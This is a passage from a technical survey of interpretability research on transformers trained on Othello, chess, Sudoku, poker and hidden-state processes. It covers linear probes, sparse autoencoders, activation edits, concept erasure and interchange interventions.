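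They then used 729 yes-or-no probes, one for each cell and digit, to predict which digits were still possible in each cell. In layers 4 to 6, these probes got the full set of possible digits exactly right. Finally, they used 243 probes to predict whether a given digit already appeared in a given row, column or box. These were also exact in the middle layers and stayed accurate in the last layer, where the probes for possible digits got worse.

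The rules explain this pattern. A digit is possible in an empty cell if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box. If r, c and b are each 1 when the digit is present in the row, column or box and 0 when it is missing, the quantity

½ − r − c − b

is positive only when the digit is possible. A linear probe can compute this from the row, column and box facts. The directions of the probes for possible digits suggest that this is what happens. Suppose each direction is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the row, column and box. Two cells that share only a row would then have a cosine similarity of 1/3, and two cells that share a row and a box would have 2/3. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and nearly 0 for cells with nothing in common.

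Knowing which digits each row, column and box contains doesn't determine which digit is in a cell. For example, a grid could have 5s in row 1, column 1 and in row 2, column 4. Moving them to row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1 changes all four cells, but the same rows, columns and boxes still contain a 5. A network that kept only these facts could rule out illegal 5s equally well in both grids, but no probe of its activations could tell the grids apart.

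To test whether the network uses these facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 starting grids and the next placement in each, such as a 5 in a certain cell. They recorded the activations x before the placement and y after it. For the cell's row, column and box, they then copied the part of y that lay along the probe's direction w (scaled to length 1) into x:

x′ = x + Σ (w·y − w·x) w.

The edited activations should encode that the row, column and box already contain the digit, so the network should no longer predict placing it there. The edit changed the network's top prediction in 99% of cases. At the most sensitive layer, the score for the original placement fell by about 25 points, from an average of 16.8.

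The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because edits to the first three layers, where the network had not yet formed a stable representation of these facts, also changed the top prediction in 95% to 99% of cases. The new prediction was a legal placement on the original grid about as often after these early edits (69% to 72%) as after edits to the two most sensitive layers (73% to 76%). The size of the drop distinguishes the layers better, at 9 to 15 points in the first three and about 24 in the two most sensitive. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they tried only one kind of edit, on one network and one type of puzzle.

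Even so, the study is a warning for work that assumes one feature per cell, as most research on Othello, chess and mazes has done. If Kniazev and Fijalkow had stopped after the first 81 probes, they would have reported that the network had only a patchy representation of the grid. It seems sensible to write down the rules and probe for the quantities in them, as well as for the board as a person would draw it.

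The choice of score can also hide a concept. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied their row, column and box probes later in a solution, the share of exact answers fell towards zero. But the AUROC of the middle-layer probes, which doesn't depend on a cutoff between yes and no, stayed at 1.0. By then the grid had filled up, so most digits were present almost everywhere and the cutoffs learned from the starting grids no longer fitted.

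### Probabilities over hidden states

An Othello transcript determines the board exactly, but in many other processes the past leaves several states possible, and a good predictor has to track how likely each one is. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) probed for these probabilities, the full set of which they call a belief state.

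Their processes move between a few hidden states and emit a token at each step. For each token x there is a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. If η is the row of current probabilities, then after seeing x an ideal observer has

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

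One of their examples repeats a simple cycle: a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. The hidden state is which of these three comes next. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is a 1. It could be the fixed 1 (probability 1/3) or a random bit that came out as 1 (probability 1/6). Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives a 2/3 chance that the random bit comes next and a 1/3 chance that a new cycle begins. The table continues the calculation.

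| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the beliefs differ. If the next token is 0, the token after that must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A network that kept only its next-token prediction would lose this difference and make worse predictions later. A causal state is the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible prediction of the future. Shai and colleagues note that the belief states to which a process keeps returning correspond to its causal states.

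They trained small transformers, with 4 layers and a residual stream 64 numbers wide, on two harder processes. The first has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. A linear regression from the final activations to the probabilities of the three hidden states reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

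The second process emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or, and it has 36 belief states. No single layer contained the whole pattern, so the usual practice of probing one layer at a time would have missed it. A regression on the activations of all layers together recovered it. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore retained information that it didn't need to predict the next token.

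Shai and colleagues showed that the belief states can be decoded, but they did not test whether the network uses them. Their processes also had only three to five hidden states. A board game has far more possible boards than the residual stream has dimensions, so a network could represent a probability for each board only in compressed form. This problem hardly applies to Othello, because a player who has seen every move can assign probability 1 to a single board.

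### Poker hands and player skill

Beliefs matter more in poker because players don't see each other's cards. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GPT-2's design on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. They first probed for the type of hand a player holds, such as a pair or two pair, which the visible cards determine exactly. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%.

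This resembles the gap for black and white in Othello and may have a similar cause. Two cards make a pair if their ranks match, whatever the ranks are, and checking for a match is the same kind of problem as an exclusive-or. Kamel and colleagues found several separate clusters of pairs in plots of the activations, and they suggest that each cluster contains particular kinds of pair, such as jacks or kings. If so, a linear probe for "pair of jacks" might work where one for "pair" does poorly, but they did not report testing this.

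For beliefs, Kamel and colleagues probed for equity, a player's chance of winning as estimated by simulation with the other players' cards hidden. A nonlinear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with these estimates, so they explained about a third of the variation. This is modest evidence for a belief state. Equity is a single number, whereas a belief state assigns a probability to every combination of hidden cards. The signal was strongest in the earliest layers and faded later. Kamel and colleagues take the fading to mean that deeper layers keep only what they need for prediction. But a strong signal in the first layer could also mean that the probe, rather than the model, is estimating equity from the player's cards. Training a probe on the raw cards would help settle this.

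A network trained on human games may also represent the players. Othello-GPT's synthetic games consisted of random moves, so they contained no skill to detect, but human chess games reflect the players' skill. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes linear probes for White's Elo rating, a standard measure of chess strength. The first probes predicted the rating as a number. This was a poor test of whether training mattered, because many players have similar ratings, and even a probe on a network with random weights was off by only 215 points on average. The study then trained probes to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, and the probe on the trained network did significantly better than the probe on the random one.

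### Finding concepts without naming them first

All of these probes required someone to think of the concept. A sparse autoencoder is a way to look for concepts without deciding on them beforehand, which makes it especially attractive for large language models, where nobody has a complete list. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as

x ≈ f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + b.

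The vectors dᵢ are directions from a learned set, often many times larger than the number of dimensions in x, and b is a constant vector. Each number fᵢ(x) is zero or positive and says how strongly feature i is active. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ fᵢ(x),

where x̂ is the rewritten vector. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder tries to describe each vector with only a few features. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to work out what it stands for.

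Knowing whether an autoencoder's features are the right ones is difficult. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used chess and Othello as a test, because researchers can at least list the facts about a board. They listed 128 facts for Othello, such as "there is a black disc on D5", and 768 for chess. For each game, they trained more than 500 autoencoders on activations after the sixth layer of an eight-layer network.

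Their first metric, coverage, asks whether single features match single facts. A feature counts as "on" when it exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and each fact gets the F1 score of the feature that predicts it best:

coverage = average over all facts g of maxᵢ F1(feature i, g).

The second metric, board reconstruction, measures how well the board can be recovered from all the features together. Karvonen and colleagues first used 1,000 games to find, for each feature, the facts that were true at least 95% of the time when the feature was on. On another 1,000 games, they predicted a fact whenever any feature linked to it was on, and compared the resulting boards with the true ones. The table gives their best results.

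| Game and metric | Autoencoder on a random network | Autoencoder on the trained network | Linear probe on the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders recovered most of the board, but usually not as one feature per square. A feature for a common arrangement of several discs would explain both results. When the feature is on, all of those discs are almost certainly there, which helps reconstruct the board. But if the arrangement includes a disc on D5, the feature misses every other position with a disc on D5, so its F1 score for that square is low. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which Karvonen and colleagues interpret as a sign that the autoencoders don't capture everything in the activations.

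Researchers chose the list of facts, as Karvonen and colleagues admit, so the test has the same weakness as a probe. An autoencoder trained on the Sudoku network might find every row, column and box feature and still get a poor coverage score if the list contained only the digits in cells. Even in Othello, Karvonen and colleagues avoided the choice between "mine/yours" and "black/white" labels only by using activations from just before White's moves, where the two ways of labelling discs agree.

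Board games may also be an unusually hard test for this method. A board with 30 discs has 30 facts to represent at once, but the training penalty favours using few active features, so merging discs that often occur together can reduce the penalty. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that some layers of a smaller Othello network had nearly 128 features active at a time, as many as the network has dimensions. It compares this with the 10 to 20 that others found in a 512-dimensional layer of a language model. A poor result in Othello therefore doesn't imply an equally poor result on text.

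Researchers have since mostly studied what else can be learned from the features. In a 2025 study, Du and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of an Othello network and looked for features that predicted whether a disc was stable, meaning that no later move could flip it. They found some, mainly in layers 2 to 4, but the results varied between two random seeds, and they concede that the features may represent simpler things, such as occupied edges and corners. That seems likely to be at least part of the answer, because a disc in a corner is always stable, so a feature for "this corner is occupied" would predict its stability perfectly.

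Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested features on a task that doesn't require one feature per square. They ran Othello-GPT on games containing illegal moves and tried to detect those moves, without labels, from how far the activations moved between turns. The AUROC was about 0.68 on the raw activations. Some of the eight sparse autoencoder designs they tested did better, and the best reached about 0.75. The gain is modest, and it depends on choosing the right design, which requires labels. Their linear probes, trained with labels, accurately separated legal from illegal moves and could also distinguish the different ways of breaking the rules.

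### Does each concept have its own direction?

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both rely on it. For a time Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample, because nonlinear probes could read the board and linear ones couldn't. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing the board from simpler concepts that the network represents linearly, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the researchers behind the original study, thought the representation was nonlinear. Olah was right, and because his prediction could easily have failed, this is better evidence for the hypothesis than a linear probe that worked at the first attempt.

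But being able to change the labels also makes the linear representation hypothesis harder to refute. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance appears in Newton's law of gravity. If researchers can redefine the concept after every failure, they can always find something linear. The new labels in Othello and Sudoku are more convincing because they follow from the rules and led to further predictions that proved correct, such as the cosine similarities between the Sudoku probes.

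A network can do its task well without representing concepts linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the exclusive-or process perfectly, even though its belief states are not linear in the activations. It therefore seems that training tends to produce linear representations. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this is because a matrix multiplication can easily pick out any combination of linear features, but they don't claim a full explanation.

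The best-known exceptions to one direction per concept come from language models. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that the days of the week lie on a circle in activation space, and so do the months. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, day k is at roughly

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

in some plane. Adding two days rotates the point by two sevenths of a turn, and Sunday comes out next to Monday. The study presents evidence that models use these circles to answer questions such as which day is two days from Monday. GPT-2 had the circles as well but could not do the sums.

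Representing the days of the week as a circle conflicts with the strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each concept has one direction and the position along it gives the concept's value. A single direction can't arrange seven days in a cycle. But a linear probe with a separate score for each day can still identify the day, because each point on the circle lies furthest out in its own direction. Similarly, a linear map recovers the belief states that Shai and colleagues found, but those states need at least two dimensions. A linear probe's success therefore doesn't show that a concept has just one direction, and an edit along one direction may not move the network cleanly from one value to another.

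*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges the view that Llama-3.1-8B represents the days of the week as a circle. One of its experiments uses 6,720 prompts that express different degrees of doubt between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and compares the resulting activations with a fitted ring. If the model places days along a continuous ring, doubt between Monday and Wednesday might produce activations close to those for Tuesday. There is no reason to expect this if each day has its own direction out from a common centre, like the spokes of a wheel.

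## Editing activations along a probe's direction

A probe that predicts a concept shows that the activations correlate with it. In real games, the colour of the disc on D5 correlates with the moves that produced it, the colours of the neighbouring discs and the set of legal replies, so a probe for the colour may partly rely on any of these. To separate the colour from these other features, researchers run the network twice on the same moves, and in the second run they edit the activations until the probe predicts a white disc on D5. The two runs differ only in the edit, so any change in the predicted moves must come from it.

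### From a probe to an edit

Li and colleagues had to edit along a nonlinear probe, which has no single direction for each colour. They therefore reversed the probe's training procedure, keeping its weights fixed and adjusting the activations to lower the loss:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x.

B′ is the target board for the probe's output, p(x) is the probe's current output, L is the loss between the two, and α sets the step size. The derivative shows how quickly the loss would rise if each of the 512 numbers in x increased, so subtracting it lowers the loss. Several such steps change the probe's output to B′, which differs from the true board in one square.

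With a linear probe, Nanda and colleagues could skip the optimisation. The probe's weights for "mine" on D5 already form a direction w in activation space, so they simply added it:

x′ = x + αw.

Adding the "mine" direction for a square turns an opponent's disc into the player's own, and adding the "empty" direction erases a disc. Researchers can change several squares at once by summing the directions for each change. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, did this with a 12-layer transformer trained on chess games. After White moved a pawn to e4 and Black moved one to d5, the model gave a 75.8% probability to capturing the black pawn. They subtracted the directions for black pawns on d5 and e7 and added those for black pawns on d7 and e5, which left the e4 pawn with no legal move. The model then gave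 almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the pawn on d2.

Both formulas leave the size of the push to the researcher, but for a linear probe one can calculate the smallest change that produces a chosen reading. Let the reading be w·x and the target t. Any part of the change perpendicular to w makes the edit longer without affecting the reading, so the shortest edit runs along w:

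x′ = x + ((t − w·x) / ‖w‖²) w.

If w = (1, 2) and x = (3, 1), the reading is 5. To reach −5, the edit adds −10/5 = −2 times w. The new vector is (1, −3), with a reading of 1 − 6 = −5. If w is the difference between a softmax probe's weights for "mine" and "yours", the reading is the log odds of "mine" against "yours". Reversing its sign turns odds of 99 to 1 into 1 to 99.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen's 2024 study, includes a version in which the edit may run along some other direction v:

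x′ = x − sv, where s = (w·x − t) / (v·w).

Karvonen set the target probe value to −10. The method worked, but it consistently did about 1% to 2% worse than using one fixed strength for all edits, so hitting an exact probe value evidently doesn't guarantee the best effect on the network.

### Removing a concept

Researchers can also remove a concept's value and see whether the network's predictions get worse, an approach called amnesic probing. The simplest removal sets the target in the formula above to zero:

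x′ = x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w.

This probe now gives the same reading for every activation vector, but a newly trained probe may still find the concept along another direction. Researchers therefore use iterative null-space projection, in which they repeatedly train a linear probe and remove its direction until a new probe trained on what remains does no better than guessing. For a yes-or-no concept, each round deletes one dimension of the activations, along with anything else the network stored there.

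LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does the removal in one step. A linear probe can't achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if the average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept. LEACE makes these averages equal while keeping the mean squared change to the activations as small as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, let d be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activation vector vary together. The edit is

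x′ = x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d.

If we average this over each group, the difference between the new averages is d − d = 0.

Removing "mine or yours" for D5 should make the network's predictions less certain for moves that depend on D5, whereas flipping the disc should make it predict specific new moves. A general loss of accuracy is much easier to cause by accident, so researchers need to compare a removal with deleting the same number of random directions. A removal that does no harm is also hard to interpret, because all these methods remove only what a linear probe can detect. Erasing "black or white" from the occupied squares in Othello-GPT would probably change little. The activations for black and white discs should be nearly the same when averaged over both players' turns, and the network could still use "mine" and "yours".

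### Which layer, how hard and how often

Li and colleagues found that a single edit may not last. In one example they flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, and the probe's reading changed to match, but after layer 6 it returned to the original colour. They had edited only the vector at the latest move, so the next block could bring back the old information from earlier positions. They therefore repeated the edit after every layer up to the last, and in the later layers the network stopped restoring the old colour. Starting at layer 4 worked best. Earlier layers don't yet represent the board reliably, and edits to only the deepest layers changed the probe's reading but left the network too little computation to work out the new moves.

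Nanda and colleagues also had to edit more than one layer, but a single edit can be enough. In an example from Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (2024), one edit at layer 4 flips two discs, and the network predicts almost exactly the right moves. Karvonen tested single-layer edits more systematically by deleting a piece in an 8-layer chess model and checking whether the model's next moves were legal without that piece.

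| Edited layer | Legal moves (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 47.6 |
| 4 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 85.5 |
| 6 | 77.2 |
| 7 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 |

Without any edit, 41.0% of the model's moves were legal on the altered board. The edits at layers 1 and 2 therefore made the output worse, and the edit at layer 8 had almost no effect. Editing the best single layer came within five percentage points of the 90.4% achieved by editing four layers, but it required a larger change to the activations.

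Edits tend to work best slightly before the layer where probes are most accurate. In this chess model, edits worked best at layer 5 and probes at layer 6. Davis and colleagues got their best edits between layers 3 and 7, while their probes peaked at layers 7 and 8. Baldwin replaced the entire activation vector in an Othello network with one computed from the desired state of all 64 squares. Over roughly 28,000 such edits, the network gave illegal moves the least probability when he edited layer 4 or 5, although his probes were most accurate at layer 6. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) report in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that edits at the last two layers of an Othello network don't affect its moves. By then the network has probably already used its representation of the board, even though a probe can still read it. Testing edits at different layers is therefore a better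 way to choose one than comparing probe accuracy.

The right strength varies as well. Davis and colleagues scaled each push to the activations it was changing:

x′ = x + η‖x̃‖ u/‖u‖,

where u is the probe's direction, x̃ is the activation vector after the network's standard rescaling step, and η is the strength. They used 0.5. Much smaller values did little or nothing, and values above 5 made the model output nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, tried strengths from 0 to 2 on 500 chess games. Edits succeeded 92% of the time at a suitable strength such as 0.3, but the range that worked was narrow and became narrower as the game went on. Its centre at move x was about 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ. Davis and Sukthankar suspect that activations contain finer detail later in a game, which a large push overwrites.

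Editing along a probe's direction may fail even at the best layer and strength. Brodjian and colleagues tried a range of both and found that a network could respond correctly to a changed state that they could not produce by editing along any probe direction.

### Scoring the edits in Othello

Li and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. For each board, they compared the legal moves after the edit with an equal number of the network's most probable moves. The error is the number of false positives plus the number of false negatives. For example, if C4, D3 and E6 are legal after an edit and the network's top three moves are C4, D3 and F5, then F5 is a false positive and E6 is a false negative, so the error is 2.

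Nanda and colleagues used the same score. The table gives the mean error for both studies. The figures without an edit measure the network's ordinary predictions against the legal moves on the altered board.

| Study | Edit | Error without edit | Error with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Change one disc, reachable board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | Change one disc, unreachable board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
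| Nanda and colleagues | Flip one disc | 2.723 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Erase one disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Flip one disc after move 30 | 1.988 | 0.112 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Subtract the "flipped" direction | 1.686 | 0.486 |

A mean error of 0.12 amounts to about 60 wrong moves over 1,000 boards, so the network got every move right on at least 94% of them. Nanda and colleagues found that adding a linear direction worked as well as gradient descent on the nonlinear probe, which had mean errors of 0.12 for flipping and 0.11 for erasing. Because the network might use simpler shortcuts late in the game, they tested positions after move 30 separately and found that the board edits still controlled its moves.

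The "flipped" direction marks the discs that the latest move turned over. Nanda and colleagues chose one of these discs at random, subtracted its "flipped" direction, and compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal if the disc had kept its old colour. The error fell by about 71%, so the network makes some use of this concept, but changing it controls the moves much less completely than changing the disc's colour directly.

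This score ignores how the network divides its probability among the top moves. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how far the predictions were from equal probability for every legal move, and the results showed a similar pattern. They tried to prevent side effects by adding a penalty for changes to the other 63 squares:

loss = loss on the edited square + β × loss on the other squares.

In a test that started at layer 5, the mean error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, depending on β, so the penalty didn't clearly help.

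The unreachable boards test whether the network has only learned which moves go with familiar positions. No training game could have produced these boards, so the network can't have stored their legal moves. Its later layers must combine information about individual squares in a way that also works for new combinations. But each edited board differs from the one in the transcript by only one square, and a move's legality depends only on the lines of discs running out from the square played. Most of those lines will have occurred in training, so a large collection of local rules, each covering a few squares, could pass this test as well as a general procedure could. Such rules would still have to take the colours from the edited activations, so the result supports a causal role for the network's board representation but doesn't show how the network computes legal moves from it.

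Erasing a disc also creates an impossible situation, because the transcript still contains the move that filled the square, and in training a played square is never empty again. The error of 0.02 shows that an edit can override even this regularity.

### Deleting pieces and changing skill in chess

These edits worked on a network trained on random games. According to *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Nanda and colleagues got poor results with the same techniques on the Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that this network had been trained on too little data. He trained an 8-layer and a 16-layer chess model on 16 million human games, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello data.

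He then tested edits on 5,000 positions. In each, he identified the piece the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece and square from the model's activations. For a white pawn on C2, for example, he subtracted the "my pawn" direction for C2. He left the transcript unchanged, drew five moves from the edited model, and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece. The share of legal moves rose from 40.5% to 92.0% for the larger model and from 41.0% to 90.4% for the smaller one. When he tuned the edit's strength separately for each move, the share reached about 98%, an estimate of the best result this kind of edit could achieve.

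The edits had side effects. In one example, the edit removed the pawn on C2 from the probe's picture of the board but also made the other pawns less distinct. After the edit, only 85.4% of the larger model's moves were legal on the original board. The drop is partly a sign that the edit worked, because a model that treats C2 as empty can move a queen there, which the original board doesn't allow.

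Karvonen also edited the model's estimate of the players' skill. He averaged the activations from 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games between weak ones. Adding the resulting direction to the activations should make the model play better, and subtracting it should make the model play worse. Each version played 5,000 games against the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, roughly 1300 Elo. The table gives the percentage of games won, counting a draw as half a win.

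| Model and starting position | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The small gains from the standard position may reflect the limits of the models, since they played worse than the average player in their training games. Games that open with random moves look like weak play, and a model trained to predict the next move may continue in the same style. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation. Adding the skill direction then restored some of the ability the model had but wasn't using.

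The gains are better evidence than the losses, because almost any damage to the activations would make a model lose more often, although Karvonen guarded against this by using only edits that kept more than 98% of moves legal. Damage seems unlikely to more than double a win rate. Editing along the skill probe's own direction also raised the win rate after random moves, to 42.2% for the larger model and 24.7% for the smaller one.

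### Could a strong push force the answer?

A large enough change to the activations will change almost any network's output. An edit might therefore change the move scores directly and bypass whatever the network normally does with the board.

We can calculate such a direct effect for a linear edit. The score for a move is u·x, where x is the final activation vector and u is the move's row in the network's last matrix. If no later layer responds to the edit, adding αw changes the score by α(u·w). Apart from a final rescaling, this change is the same on every board. But the moves that should become legal depend on the board. Turning D5 white after Black opens with C5 makes B5, D3 and F5 legal, while the same flip twenty moves later may make quite different moves legal. Adding a fixed amount to each move's score could hardly produce a mean error as low as 0.10 over 1,000 positions, so the later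 layers must be combining the edited square with the others.

The results by layer fit this explanation. The edit at layer 8 barely affected the chess model, and edits at the last two layers had no effect in the Othello network of Hazineh and colleagues. If edits acted directly on the scores, they should work very well at the last layer, because no later layer could undo them. A stronger push doesn't necessarily produce the desired output. Baldwin trained an Othello network on games whose players favoured one corner, then pushed it towards a different corner. A moderate push changed its top move, but a stronger one made it give all moves, legal or not, similar probabilities.

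Davis and colleagues compared edits along probe directions with edits of the same length along random directions, across a total of 498,058 edits. Random edits left the chess model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, while probe edits left it unchanged only 0.05% of the time. After the probe edits, the model gave 88.8% of its probability to moves that were legal on the altered board, compared with 41% without an edit. The size of the edits alone can't explain this effect. But a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction the network uses, so this is a weak control.

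Davis and colleagues also tried directions that do contain information about the game. When they added the activations from six tokens later at the same strength, the model gave only 62.0% of its probability to moves legal on the later board. With directions from sparse autoencoders, the share of legal moves on the target board was about 41%, hardly better than with no edit. Only directions from probes trained directly on the activations had a strong and specific effect.

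Another control is to edit squares that shouldn't matter. Li and colleagues changed each square in turn and recorded the drop in the probability of the network's chosen move:

importance of square s = probability before editing s − probability after editing s.

In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always those that made the move legal. When a move trapped several discs in a line, only the first, next to the new disc, mattered. This agrees with the rules, because if that disc already belonged to the player, the move would trap nothing along that line, but if a later disc did, the move would still trap those before it. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which would make sense if it had learned something about good moves.

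Mistakes can also show whether an edit changes the network's predictions by changing its internal board. Baldwin flipped a white disc on A1 to black, which should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the network wrongly gave B4 a low probability. The directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so the edit had also turned B2 black, and the low probability was correct for the board that the probe now read. He also edited whose turn it was at an early layer, and the network rebuilt its board in the middle layers from the other player's point of view. It got some squares wrong and predicted two illegal moves. These are individual examples, but if the edits had acted directly on the move scores, there would be no reason to expect errors that match the network's altered board.

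## Swapping activations between inputs

Researchers who edit along a probe's direction have to choose the size of the edit. Activation patching avoids that choice by copying in a value that the network computed on another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and save the activations of one component, such as the residual stream after one layer. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence, replacing that component's activations with the saved ones. If the model answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where the landmark is.

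The result shows where the information passes, but not what the information is. The component might hold the identity of the landmark, the name of the city or the finished answer, and copying the whole activation transfers everything it holds. To test for one particular concept, researchers need to predict an effect that would occur only if the component held that concept.

An interchange intervention tests a guess about where a network stores a variable. Researchers write down an algorithm that the network might be using, with named intermediate variables, and guess which part of the activations holds one of them. They run the network on a base input and a source input, copy that part of the activations from the source run into the base run, and make the same swap for the variable in the algorithm. If the guess is right, the network and the algorithm should produce the same output.

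### Predicting the result of a swap

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, used a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, a, b, c and d. The output is True if the two pairs match in kind, meaning that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones:

output = ((a=b) = (c=d)).

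An obvious algorithm computes whether "a=b" and whether "c=d", then compares the two results. The table shows the output this algorithm predicts when the value of "a=b" comes from the source input and everything else comes from the base input.

| Base input | Its output | Source input | Its output | Output after swapping "a=b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B, C, D) | True | (E, E, F, F) | True | False |
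| (A, B, C, D) | True | (E, F, G, G) | False | True |
| (A, A, B, C) | False | (D, E, F, F) | False | True |

In the top row, both inputs give True. The swap sets the algorithm's value for the first pair to "equal", but the second pair, C and D, is still unequal, so the output should become False. A network could not produce False by repeating the answer from either run.

Swaps can also distinguish algorithms that give the same answers on ordinary inputs. Suppose a network only stores object a and does all the comparing in its last step. Take (A, B, C, D) as the base and (B, E, F, G) as the source. Swapping the value of "a=b" should change nothing, because the first pair is unequal in both inputs. Swapping object a gives the last step (B, B, C, D), where the first pair is equal, so the output becomes False.

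### Causal abstraction

If the outputs agreed for every possible swap, the algorithm would be a causal abstraction of the network. More exactly, let τ be a translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction under τ if, for every input x and every intervention I,

τ(network on x after I) = algorithm on τ(x) after τ(I).

Intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's variables gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. This requirement is much stronger than giving the same answers, since the algorithm must also predict what happens when someone intervenes on the network partway through its computation.

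Trained networks rarely meet it perfectly, so researchers report the share of swaps that come out as predicted, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). With n inputs and one swapped variable,

IIA = (1/n²) Σ [N(b ← s) = A(b ← s)],

where the sum runs over every base b and source s, N(b ← s) is the network's output after the swap, A(b ← s) is the algorithm's, and the bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 if not.

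As with probes, the score needs a baseline. If half of all pairs are equal, copying a part of the activations that doesn't affect the output still scores 50% on hierarchical equality, because the base and source agree on "a=b" half the time, and in those cases the output shouldn't change. Copying the entire state also scores 50%, because the network then gives the source's answer, which is right when the two inputs agree on "c=d".

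### Learning where to swap

Early interchange interventions copied whole neurons, which works only if each variable has neurons to itself. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that should output True when its two inputs, p and q, are both 1. It computes

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

and outputs True if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It is always right. Now take p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = q = 1 as the source, and try to swap p by copying h₁. The source's h₁ is 0.60 and the base's h₂ is 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the output is False, although with p = 1 and q = 1 it should be True.

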